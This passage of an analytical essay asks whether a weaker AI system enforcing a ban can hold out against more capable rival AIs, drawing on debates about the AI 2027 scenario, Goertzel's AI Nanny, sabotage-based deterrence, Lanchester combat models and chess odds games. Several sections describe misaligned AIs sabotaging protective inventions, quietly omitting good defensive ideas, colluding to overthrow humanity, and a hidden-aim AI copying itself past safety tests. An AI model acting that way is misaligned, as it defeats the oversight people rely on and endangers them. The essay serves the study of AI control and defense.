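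Buterin also distrusts centralized defenses, because a powerful AI could subvert them and use them to attack. This risk applies directly to any single system that guards a ban. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a copy of the essay annotated by him and others, agrees that armor is better where there is a choice, but points out that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible.

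### How the scenario's authors and others replied

Kokotajlo sees no contradiction in the scenario. Its world has marvellous new technologies, but he pictures the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that misaligned AIs do almost all the inventing. These AIs would sabotage any protective invention that threatened their plans. He concedes that the scenario doesn't spell this out, as far as he remembers. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued similarly in the comments that if every leading AI belongs to one coalition, the coalition can supply poor defenses or none.

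Tom Davidson, who also writes on AI risk, asked whether the AIs could hold back without being caught. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts to list the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare that list with the AI's own. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo compared this to OpenAI's situation, where outside experts could probably name ten good ways for the company to avoid concentrating power in its own hands, and it might well be doing none of them, yet there is no outcry. Lukas Finnveden, another writer on the subject, replied that pressure from the US government and most of civil society would change OpenAI's behavior, and that OpenBrain's staff have that sort of power over their AIs. "OK, fair," Kokotajlo wrote, provided that the whole company wanted the defenses and distrusted its AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted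 it and a few worried junior employees. Davidson still expected the staff to check, because they don't want to die. Kokotajlo finally replied that they couldn't tell an AI with slightly different priorities from a malicious one, or couldn't get enough colleagues to agree.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind a friendly AI could safely be. Kokotajlo granted that a trustworthy rival superintelligence could foil any particular plan, including one with bioweapons, but feared that a six-month lag would be too much. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, though he expected making an AI trustworthy to take longer than that. Davidson thought six months was fine, because both a takeover and large building programs take years. Kokotajlo didn't answer him, and neither gave a calculation. If each side needs three years of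 construction, a defender that starts six months late is five-sixths finished when the attacker is ready. That might be plenty for air filters, since each one helps, but it would help little with software, where an attacker that finds a flaw first can use it the same day.

Buterin's loyal analyzers have a further problem, because in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, thought it might matter more whether people could *check* an AI's loyalty by 2028. The AIs would have to hide any method of checking, which he considered probably feasible for superintelligent systems but a real constraint for those only somewhat above human level. The exchange ended there, but a defender with deliberately modest abilities has an advantage because people can check it more easily.

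Finnveden raised the possibility that several misaligned AIs would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Drexler regards such collusion as fragile and easy to disrupt, and Davidson partly shared that view. Davidson asked why an AI wouldn't side with people and expose the others, given that people can back their promises with courts. Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make a generous enough offer, even if such an offer would prevent the takeover. Davidson came to accept that superintelligent AIs would eventually learn to make useful deals, while people might not. But he noted that only a few people need to make the offer, and that some AIs might settle for a small share. Finnveden agreed that some AIs might, but doubted that a few individuals could give them lasting bargaining power without a government's help.

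Yudkowsky, who said he had not yet read the essay, attacked the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of the delusions chatbots have induced in some users, and why nobody had built one beforehand. Nobody in the thread answered him. His example is evidence that people neglect to build defenses, a serious problem for both Drexler and Buterin, but it doesn't show that a defense already in place would fail.

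Some of the disagreement was about what counts as holding out. Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's conditions might prevent a sudden, total victory, but argued that the defender would still have to win the war that followed. Even with a power grid that resists hacking, France would have to defeat a robot army built by the industries of the United States and China. Finnveden replied that independent local forces were supposed to solve this, though he doubted that AI police could match a national army.

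Kokotajlo predicted that the defensive tools would arrive too late, and he challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, showing step by step how the misaligned AIs fail to take over. Buterin did not take part in the thread. Kokotajlo also asked Davidson for something similar, but Davidson did not produce it in the thread. Until someone writes such a scenario, it is hard to judge whether the proposed defenses would fit together in time.

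In Kokotajlo's ending, though, the AIs "are the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards". A defender that holds the servers, licences and supplies has the better hand, even if its attackers are more capable. His pessimism about facing AIs with both advantages therefore doesn't settle whether such a defender could hold out.

### Why one lost domain might be enough

In their post on AI offense and defense, Barten and Martin go through the areas where such a contest might take place and give ratings they call speculative. The defense they consider uses AI that is itself powerful enough to take over the world, so their defender, like Drexler's, isn't assumed to be weaker than the attackers.

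| Domain | Balance now | What advanced AI could add to attack | What it could add to defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors attack | Rapid creation of new pathogens | Faster detection, widely distributed countermeasures |
| Computer networks | Moderately favors attack | Automated discovery and use of flaws, self-copying | Automatic patching, mathematical proofs about code |
| Information, whole populations | Unclear, perhaps favors attack | Propaganda on a huge scale | Fact-checking, help with decisions |
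| Information, individuals | Unclear, depends on context | Arguments tailored to one person | Personal AI advisers |
| Physical security | Depends on context | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, rapid response, stronger buildings |
| Control of economic niches | Uncertain | Legal and illegal ways to gain resources | Filling the niches first |

The ratings describe the balance today, while Buterin argues about a later world in which people have installed the filters and repaired the software. Both could therefore be right about biology and computer security, even though they seem to disagree. If they are, the danger would be greatest in the years between now and then.

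People usually make up for imperfect defenses by using several. Barten and Martin favor the "Swiss cheese" model, in which one layer stops what slips through the holes in another. They imagine a logistics AI that passes its safety tests despite having a hidden aim, then starts copying itself onto other machines. Separate systems that monitor network traffic and computing use detect the pattern, and people isolate the AI in time. The layers work in this example because the AI left traces visible from outside it.

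But layers help only if an attack has to pass through them in turn. Under Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem", the whole defense fails if attackers can win in one domain and that win is enough for a takeover. The defender is then the weakest-link player described earlier, and extra layers in one domain don't protect another.

The theorem is close to true by definition, so the substantive question is which domains are sufficient. Barten and Martin think making an incredibly deadly bioweapon is plausibly one of them. More domains might qualify when the attacker only has to defeat a ban on such a weapon, since hacking an account or persuading a single official could be enough. But an attacker that gets one forged order through the screening system still has to receive the DNA, grow the pathogen and test it. The defender has another chance to stop the attacker at each of those steps where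 it has defenses in place.

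## The view that a weaker defender holds only by stopping rivals from growing

Those further chances are worth less if the attacker improves between attempts. On one view, rivals that keep improving will wear down any fixed advantage, so the defender must stop them from growing, grow along with them, or eventually lose.

### How fast an advantage wears down

The hypothetical contest from earlier shows how this could happen. The attacker had a 14% chance of success in a single attempt and needed a sixfold gain to make the odds even. Suppose the attacker's effectiveness doubles every 4 months, its resources stay the same, and the defender doesn't improve. A sixfold gain takes about 2.6 doublings, so the odds become even after about 10 months. If the defender's effectiveness also doubles, but only every 8 months, the odds become even after about 21 months.

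In general, if R is the gain the attacker needs at the start and the doubling times are in months:

months until the odds are even = log₂ R / (1/attacker's doubling time − 1/defender's doubling time)

These doubling times are assumptions. Nobody has measured how fast AI systems get better at attacking a guarded position, and a system whose test score doubles isn't necessarily twice as good at getting past a guard.

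| Attacker's chance in a single attempt | Defender stands still | Defender doubles every 8 months | Defender doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| After 12 months | 57% | 32% | 14% |
| After 24 months | 91% | 57% | 14% |
| After 36 months | 99% | 79% | 14% |

The result depends much more on the growth rates than on the size of the head start. Doubling the defender's initial advantage from 6:1 to 12:1 would make it last only 4 months longer if the defender did not improve, or 8 months longer if it improved at half the attacker's pace. Even a 1,000-fold advantage would last only about 40 months if the defender did not improve. But if the defender doubled every 5 months instead of every 8, the original 6:1 advantage would last 52 months instead of 21, and a defender that exactly matched the attacker's pace would keep its advantage indefinitely.

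Even that defender isn't safe if the attacker can keep trying, because the 14% risk applies to each attempt. The defender would have to widen its lead, or make the attacker lose so much with each failure that it can't try many times.

The exponent *r* sets how decisive an edge in strength is, and therefore how suddenly the defender's position collapses. When *r* is high, the attacker has almost no chance until shortly before the two sides become equally strong, and almost always wins soon after. The value of *r* doesn't affect when the odds become even, because equal strengths always give each side a 50% chance.

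The model assumes that the attacker keeps improving at a steady rate. If its effectiveness levelled off at five times the starting value, its chance of success would rise to 45% and stay there. The model also assumes that enough capability can outweigh any advantage the defender has. That may be true of a screening system that has to recognize disguised DNA orders, but it isn't true of a vault whose only key is somewhere the attacker can't reach. So the defender must eventually lose only if its advantage is one that capability can outweigh, and only while its rivals improve faster than the defender does.

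Slowing rivals down can help a defender as much as improving. If the defender did not improve but lengthened the attacker's doubling time from 4 months to 12, the defender's advantage would last 31 months instead of 10. A limit on computing power might slow the attacker this way, although better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit's effect.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

An early design for an AI system that holds others back came from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He wanted to delay the *Singularity*, the point at which self-improving technology transforms the world faster than people can follow, until they knew how to make it go well. A nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves, and his system would do the same for humanity. It would have:

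- general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems throughout the world, both online and physical
- control of a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run buildings
- an explicit set of goals, and a way of choosing the actions that it calculates will best achieve them.

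Its goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to consider thoughtful suggestions that it had misread its goals, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Until then, it would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to do these things.

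Goertzel's argument has five premises. Halting technological progress is impracticable, progress lets small groups do more and more damage, and people are losing the ability to monitor it. Building a Nanny would be much easier than building something that reliably brings about a good Singularity. Permanently restraining new technology would be undesirable. He considers the first four likely but not certain, and calls the fifth a value judgment. The first premise fits awkwardly with the plan, because the Nanny's job is to hold technology back, but he presumably means that people can't do this without a Nanny. The abstract of his 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever, though the fifth premise is a reason against building one.

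Goertzel considers the objection that the Nanny might not recognize a new technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. He replies that the Nanny would be significantly smarter than people, and compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. That answer is reasonable if the inventors are unaided humans, but it doesn't help a defender whose rivals already have more capable AI systems to do their research and hide it. The Nanny avoids the weaker side's problem by being the most capable system from the start and keeping everyone else below it, which it couldn't do if it were built after stronger rivals existed.

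The Nanny's good behavior also depends on having no rivals of similar strength. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that this argument applies to systems competing with others of about the same strength, and that the Nanny would have no such competitor unless somebody got past its defenses and built one. One such failure could therefore give the Nanny both a dangerous rival and a reason to seek more power.

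### One watchdog or many

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, start from the fact that making one AI safe does nothing about the next one somebody builds. They call a fix for a single AI "local" and an arrangement that covers every AI on Earth "global". The Nanny is a global solution, but they cite a criticism by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making it safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI. A less intelligent Nanny might avoid some of this difficulty, and they describe four levels:

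1. A surveillance network without much intelligence, which could still enforce a universal ban on self-improving systems.
2. An AI built by a large international project, which relies on extensive stored knowledge more than on skill at solving new problems.
3. "AI police", a network of narrow AI systems that watch for self-improving AI and other dangers.
4. Goertzel's superhuman Nanny.

This defender is closest to the surveillance network. Turchin and his co-authors hope the network can be strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control it. They don't show that this is possible. If it is, it will likely become harder, because policing researchers takes more capability as their tools improve, while people may get no better at supervising the network.

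Turchin and colleagues also consider having many AIs watch one another instead of relying on one, which they compare to an immune system restraining a cancerous cell. The group's combined intelligence could far exceed that of any single rogue. If strengths simply add up, a hundred systems that are each a tenth as strong as the rogue are together ten times as strong. But if the group stopped improving while the rogue doubled in strength every 4 months, the rogue would catch up in about 13 months. Turchin and colleagues expect a group that shares its results openly to stay ahead of a defector for some time, "probably enough to stop the rogue AI".

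The group would also have to prevent a rogue from releasing a lethal virus before the others could respond. Proponents accept that the group might collapse into war, or into a dictatorship by one of its members. Any member that improves to keep up with possible rogues could itself go rogue. A single limited defender avoids this problem, but attackers would then need to capture only one system.

### What prevention demands of the defender

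A defender that wants to stop a rival has to find it and act before it is strong enough to win. In the version of the example where the defender stands still, it has about 10 months before the rival reaches even odds. If inspectors take 6 months to recognize a dangerous project and the governments behind the ban take 3 more to agree on a response, they have about one month left to stop it. If they have underestimated the rival's growth and its effectiveness doubles every 3 months, it reaches even odds in under 8 months, before the governments have agreed on a response. A less capable defender is especially likely to underestimate a rival in this way.

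Some signs of a rival project take little understanding to detect. A modest system could notice, for example, that a laboratory had stopped publishing. According to Turchin and colleagues, German scientists stopped publishing articles about uranium in 1939, which hinted that they were working on a bomb. However, a lack of publications is informative only if most laboratories publish, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their AI research secret.

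The defender would also need a much wider mandate. Authority over DNA orders doesn't entitle it to inspect the data centre of a company that has no interest in pathogens, but that company may be building the system that will one day get past the screening. To prevent this, the defender would have to regulate AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.) proposes such rules, which would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. States that signed such an agreement would know what they were accepting, but those that had agreed only to a ban on one kind of pathogen might refuse to let its enforcer regulate AI, and could reasonably say they had never consented to that.

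### Whether the guard becomes a ruler

A system that decides who may improve AI also has a lot of influence over medicine, industry and defense. Goertzel's Nanny could suppress any technology that interfered with its goals, which cover a large part of human life. Turchin and colleagues think that even a UN agency for controlling AI would need the power to use force and would function as a world government designed to contain AI. Even a defender of modest intelligence would then no longer be limited in any way that mattered to the people it regulated.

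Goertzel accepts that setting up a Nanny would take either unusually close cooperation between powerful governments or one party installing it without permission. He calls the idea "odious" but says the same of government, which he considers necessary anyway. He stresses that the arrangement is temporary, but suggests that people might launch the Nanny again if they still had no safe alternative after 200 years. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw when it was too late to undo the mistake.

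A better reply is to divide the defender's powers. It could detect and report suspicious projects, while courts or governments decided what to do about them. Its mandate could cover only the largest AI projects and expire unless the participating states renewed it. These limits would make it much less like a ruler, but hearings and votes would use up some of the months available to stop a rival. The states would have to decide how much delay to accept when no one yet knew how fast the rivals were growing.

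Widening the defender's mandate also gives it more opponents. Few governments openly want an unusually lethal pathogen, but many governments and companies want better AI. They would have more reason to capture the defender, since whoever controlled it could hold back everyone else's AI and exempt their own. The defender's modest abilities may also make it easier to capture.

Enforcement across borders could start a war. Turchin and colleagues point out that if an AI created in the United States stopped the creation of another in China, international law might treat this as an act of war. A country that expected such interference might attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

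### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states stop one another from dominating AI, without a central enforcer. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under what they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

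The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for example by corrupting the training process.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its power supply or cooling.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy its data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

To limit escalation, states would announce which projects they considered threatening and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack needn't kill civilians. They would also develop ways to verify what data centres were doing, eventually with the help of AI. One trigger for sabotage would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. In the model above, the attacker's doubling time could suddenly shrink at this point.

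Only part of this applies to a less capable AI defender. A state can fire a missile whether or not its AI is the best, which supports the idea that a side behind in AI can still stop the leader. But an AI enforcing a ban would depend on states to use such weapons on its behalf. The proposal also aims to stop superintelligence before anyone has it, whereas the defender's rivals are already more capable than the defender. Deterrence works on leaders who have something to lose, and a rival AI with copies in several countries might lose little if one data centre is destroyed. The defender's own data centres are also vulnerable to attack.

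It is also unclear whether Hendrycks and his co-authors are predicting sabotage or recommending it, a complaint Wildeford and Delaney make in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reads the paper as a forecast that great powers will attack their rivals' AI projects. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who writes as one of the paper's authors, says the paper claims both that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage now and that states should work to keep them so. The commenter adds that stealing a rival's AI is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. But a defender that ran a stolen system would give up the modest abilities that made it easy to supervise.

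### Can states see the threat and stop it in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that states can't watch one another's progress well enough. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but progress also depends on algorithms and data. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised senior US policymakers because a Chinese company had built a strong model with much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Research spread across many laboratories is harder to follow, and a spy sent to monitor a project can also steal from it, which could raise tensions.

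Overestimating and underestimating a rival are both dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a new model design until it was too late to respond. The commentary also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied a month later with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. They accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but argue that it does so in any race to superintelligence, and that agreed inspections and regular communication would make the race less dangerous. This is a good answer to someone who prefers an unregulated race, but it does little for the defender, which needs to find the dangerous project and isn't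 helped by others having poor visibility too.

They disagree more directly about timing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption that, at some level of progress, others can detect a project and stop it before it goes too far. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, so a rule that triggered sabotage once it began would be useless. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier trigger if those projections proved too optimistic. In the hypothetical contest, a rival whose effectiveness doubled every week would make its sixfold gain in 18 days. An earlier trigger would give the defender more time, but it would also catch more harmless projects and require a wider mandate.

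### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would follow through. Missiles in flight are unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. The attacks might also fail, since owners can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere. Most importantly, other countries can deter the sabotage. They say a 2018 US nuclear policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

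Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat doesn't need a precise trigger. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This suggests that vague threats can work, but it also supports Wildeford and Delaney's point, because the same threat might deter a cyberattack on an American data centre.

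Sabotage may also do the target too little harm to deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined state, because protecting its data centres would divert resources from research. They wrote in September 2025 that most laboratories had remarkably lax security, and that the data centres were too big and hot to hide underground easily. They also aim only to delay a destabilizing project for some years while states work out something more reliable. A delay of that length would be valuable to the defender if the states behind it were willing to risk war to get it.

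Other researchers look for ways to maintain stability without threatening to stop rivals by force. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-fueled conflict by increasing resilience, without disrupting American technological progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between states. For a defender that enforces a ban, resilience could mean vaccine stockpiles and clean indoor air, so that a forged DNA order would do less harm if it got through. The ban would still have failed, but the people it was meant to protect might avoid the catastrophe.

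## How far superior capability makes up for fewer resources

The three views disagree first about how much a lead in capability is worth. If capability can replace any amount of machinery and money, no defender is safe for long. Otherwise, a coalition with enough resources might hold out for decades. Under the ratio-form contest function, an attacker that is 50 times as effective always needs only a fiftieth of the resources. Models of combat suggest that the attacker sometimes needs far more than that.

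### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. Suppose 2,000 defending units meet 100 attacking units, and each attacking unit destroys 100 enemies in the time a defending unit takes to destroy one. If every unit can fire at every enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

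attacker's losses per hour = e_D × D

defender's losses per hour = e_A × A

D and A are the numbers of units still fighting, and e_D and e_A are the effectiveness of each unit. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the outcome with calculus, but the reasoning is short:

1. Multiply the attacker's losses by e_A × A and the defender's losses by e_D × D. Both products come to e_A × e_D × A × D, so they are equal at every moment.
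2. When A falls by a small amount, A² falls by about 2A times that amount, and the same goes for D. So e_A × A² and e_D × D² fall at the same rate.
3. The gap between those two totals therefore never changes, and the side that starts with the larger one still has units left when the other has none.

Under the *square law*, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Suppose a defender has 2,000 units and an attacker has 100, each 100 times as effective as a defending unit. Counting units in hundreds, the defender's strength is 1 × 20² = 400 and the attacker's is 100 × 1² = 100. The defender wins with about 1,730 units left. Each attacking unit would have to be 400 times as effective as a defending unit to cancel out the defender's 20-fold advantage in numbers.

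The result changes if only a few units can fight at once. With k pairs fighting, the attacker loses e_D × k units per hour and the defender loses e_A × k. The ratio of these losses doesn't depend on k or on how many units are waiting to fight, so the defender loses 100 units for each one it destroys. It would need 10,000 units to destroy all 100 attackers. With 2,000, it destroys 20, and the attacker wins with 80 units left.

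This is the *linear law*, under which strength equals effectiveness times numbers, giving the defender 20 and the attacker 100. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) associates it with one-on-one fights in sequence. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also applies a linear law to modern indirect fire, such as artillery aimed at an area, and keeps the square law for direct fire. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a small increase in numbers easily makes up for a lack of skill under the square law but not under the linear law.

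### Why a narrow passage can hurt the larger side

Military advice is usually that a smaller force should fight in narrow places, where a larger one can't use its numbers. In this case the smaller, more capable force is the attacker, so a narrow place may help the attacker instead of the defender. MacKay shows that if a force fights in N equal groups, one after another, its strength falls by a factor of N. The defender's strength of 400 drops to 100 with four groups, which makes the fight even, and to 80 with five, so the attacker wins.

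A system that screens DNA orders could have the same problem. It might run 2,000 copies of its checking program, but if each order goes to only one copy, an attacker has to fool only one weak checker. Having many copies examine the same order helps only if they work in different ways, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. A chokepoint is still worth holding, but the defender needs to run many different checks on each item that passes through it.

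Open ground might not save the defender either. MacKay considers a battle between a few very effective units and a huge number of weak ones. The strong units find targets everywhere, but the weak ones can't all reach them, so the larger side loses much of the benefit of its numbers. With the figures above, his equations imply that the defender has lost 92% of its units by the time the attacker has lost half. The 50 remaining attackers would then beat the 164 remaining defenders even under the square law.

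Neither law fits recorded battles very well. MacKay expects this, because good records tend to come from series of small engagements rather than one continuous fight. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the power to which numbers should be raised. One analysis he cites, covering a range of battles, implies an exponent of about 0.7, well below the 1.54 that the defender in the example must exceed to win. But the estimates vary so much between battles that MacKay considers this type of model of little use for predicting any particular one.

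Lanchester's laws describe attrition, in which each side gradually destroys the other. An attacker that steals one password may never have to wear the defender down. The laws are most relevant where greater numbers help the defender with a repeated task, such as finding intruders on a network or shooting down drones.

### The 3:1 rule and how armies use their forces

Soldiers have long used the rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared position. In the 1980s, analysts used it to judge whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany, and John Mearsheimer and Joshua Epstein debated it in *International Security*. Mearsheimer defended it as a statement of probability about the places where an attacker tries to break through. An attacker with a much smaller advantage along the whole front could still reach 3:1 at one point.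 Epstein answered that attackers had won many battles with lower ratios, and that a fixed ratio can't represent how a battle develops, for instance when the defender gives up ground to reduce its losses.

Even if the rule were exactly right, how much a prepared position multiplies a defending unit's effectiveness would depend on which law applies. A defender that can hold off three times its numbers has units that are three times as effective under the linear law, but nine times as effective under the square law. The rule also comes from fights between armies of broadly similar skill, so we can't use it to work out what a position is worth against an attacker that is 100 times as effective.

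In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle finds that how an army uses its forces explains victory and defeat better than its size or technology. Since the First World War, successful armies have used what he calls the *modern system*, in which they disperse, hide, use cover, coordinate infantry with artillery and other arms, and defend in depth with reserves behind the front. In March 1918, German troops using these methods broke through a British line after years of deadlock. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but could not break through a deep German defense.

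On balance, this favors a more capable attacker, because planning how to use forces is a large part of capability. The Germans who held out in 1944 were outnumbered, but they weren't less skilled. More hopefully for the defender, people can write down and teach many of these methods. A weaker AI could learn to defend in depth even if it couldn't have invented the idea.

### Why the poorer side may fight harder

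So far, each side has used everything it has, but in practice each chooses how much to commit. Hirshleifer (1991) argues that poorer contenders have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict, so they often end up closer to their richer rivals than they started. He calls this the *paradox of power*.

Suppose two sides have 200 and 100 units of resources. Each divides its resources between producing wealth and fighting over the wealth that both produce. In a ratio-form contest, each side's share of that wealth equals its share of the total fighting. Both sides face the same tradeoff between producing and fighting, so in equilibrium each puts 75 units into fighting. That is 75% of the poorer side's resources but only 38% of the richer side's. Together they produce 150 units of wealth and take 75 each, so the richer side ends up with no more wealth than the poorer side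 despite starting with twice the resources.

The effect depends on how decisive an advantage in fighting effort is. In this example, once the exponent *r* exceeds 2, the poorer side can't match the richer one even by spending everything, and the richer side takes the larger share. Hirshleifer likewise finds that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough.

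Hirshleifer's paradox could help either side, because the case doesn't specify which side is richer. A defender with only one job can commit all its resources to it, while a company that owns a rival system also wants to sell products and may spend little on defeating a ban. But if a small, determined group faces a large coalition, the coalition has other uses for its money. The argument concerns wealth and effort, and does not require either side to be smarter than the other.

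### Chess with missing pieces

Chess allows a more direct measurement because the stronger side can start without one or more pieces, in what is called an *odds game*, while the usual rules still apply. A human master playing a stronger program at odds is the closest match to the defender, with more material but less ability. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learned by playing itself, has special versions for odds games. They had played more than a million such games by December 2025.

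Players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation. The results below against Navara and Liang come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). For the Benjamin match, Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes the result from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project. Kaufman added the Caruana score later in the same thread, and he reports the Nakamura matches in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The last two rows come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

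| Leela plays without | Opponent | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (March 2024) | David Navara | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 3–7 |
| Knight (December 2024) | Awonder Liang | 3 min + 2 s a move, and longer | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight (January 2025) | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight (January 2025) | Fabiano Caruana | 3 min + 2 s a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight (2025) | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
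| Rook (mid-2025) | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook (November 2025) | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s a move | 22–9 |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight (March 2026) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14–20 |

More time to think helps the human player a great deal. Caruana, then second in the world, managed one draw in nine fast games, while Benjamin, a 60-year-old with a rating of 2473, won his match when he had an hour. Leela Chess Zero's estimates for rook odds differ by about 600 rating points between fast and slow games, which means the human's odds of winning are about 30 times higher in slow games. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Whittington objects that fast games prove little because people make careless mistakes in them. Kaufman replied that one should expect the program's rating to be several hundred points lower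 in long games. For the defender, slow games are a better guide when officials can take weeks over a decision, and fast games are a better guide when an intrusion unfolds in minutes.

The handicaps have a rough value in rating points. After the Jerusalem event, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that in slow games against the program, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report on the Benjamin match, puts the program's normal strength above 3600. Taken at face value, the knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 points and the rook for about 1,200. The Elo formula is equivalent to the ratio form, so an extra knight multiplies the human's strength by about 300, compared with the factor of three for position in the hypothetical contest. The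 estimate is crude, because ratings for programs and people come from different pools and Leela moves very quickly in these games. Still, it suggests that a modest advantage in material can offset a very large gap in skill.

The defender also has the advantage that it only needs to stop the attacker from winning, so a draw counts as a success. The scores don't show this. Benjamin lost one game in eight. The Jerusalem players, whose average rating was 2166, scored only 29% at rook odds but avoided defeat in 13 of 31 games, or 42%. A much weaker player, with a Lichess rating of 2082, reported in Kaufman's thread that he drew five of his fourteen fast games with an extra rook, although the same version of Leela had just beaten Nakamura. In the draws he posted, he locked the pawns together and then moved a knight or his king back and forth between two squares. One of these games lasted 125 moves,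 and he spent most of them moving his king.

Leela may have made some of those draws too easy. When it is well behind, it often accepts a draw by repetition, because it is set to play as if the opponent were strong enough to be its equal at those odds. An attacker whose only goal was to override the defender would keep looking for a way to do so.

When the weaker side loses, it usually makes a series of small mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as another chess program measured it, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that when giving odds, creating tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the stronger side often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. A weaker defender should therefore try to keep the contest simple, for example by exchanging pieces in chess or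 banning exceptions in a screening system.

A defending AI won't get tired or nervous as people do, but that may help it less than one would expect. Kaufman says Leela does about as well against a 2500-rated person as against a program of the same strength that imitates humans. He thinks Leela's odds versions have less of an edge over traditional chess programs.

#### How quickly the value of a handicap changes

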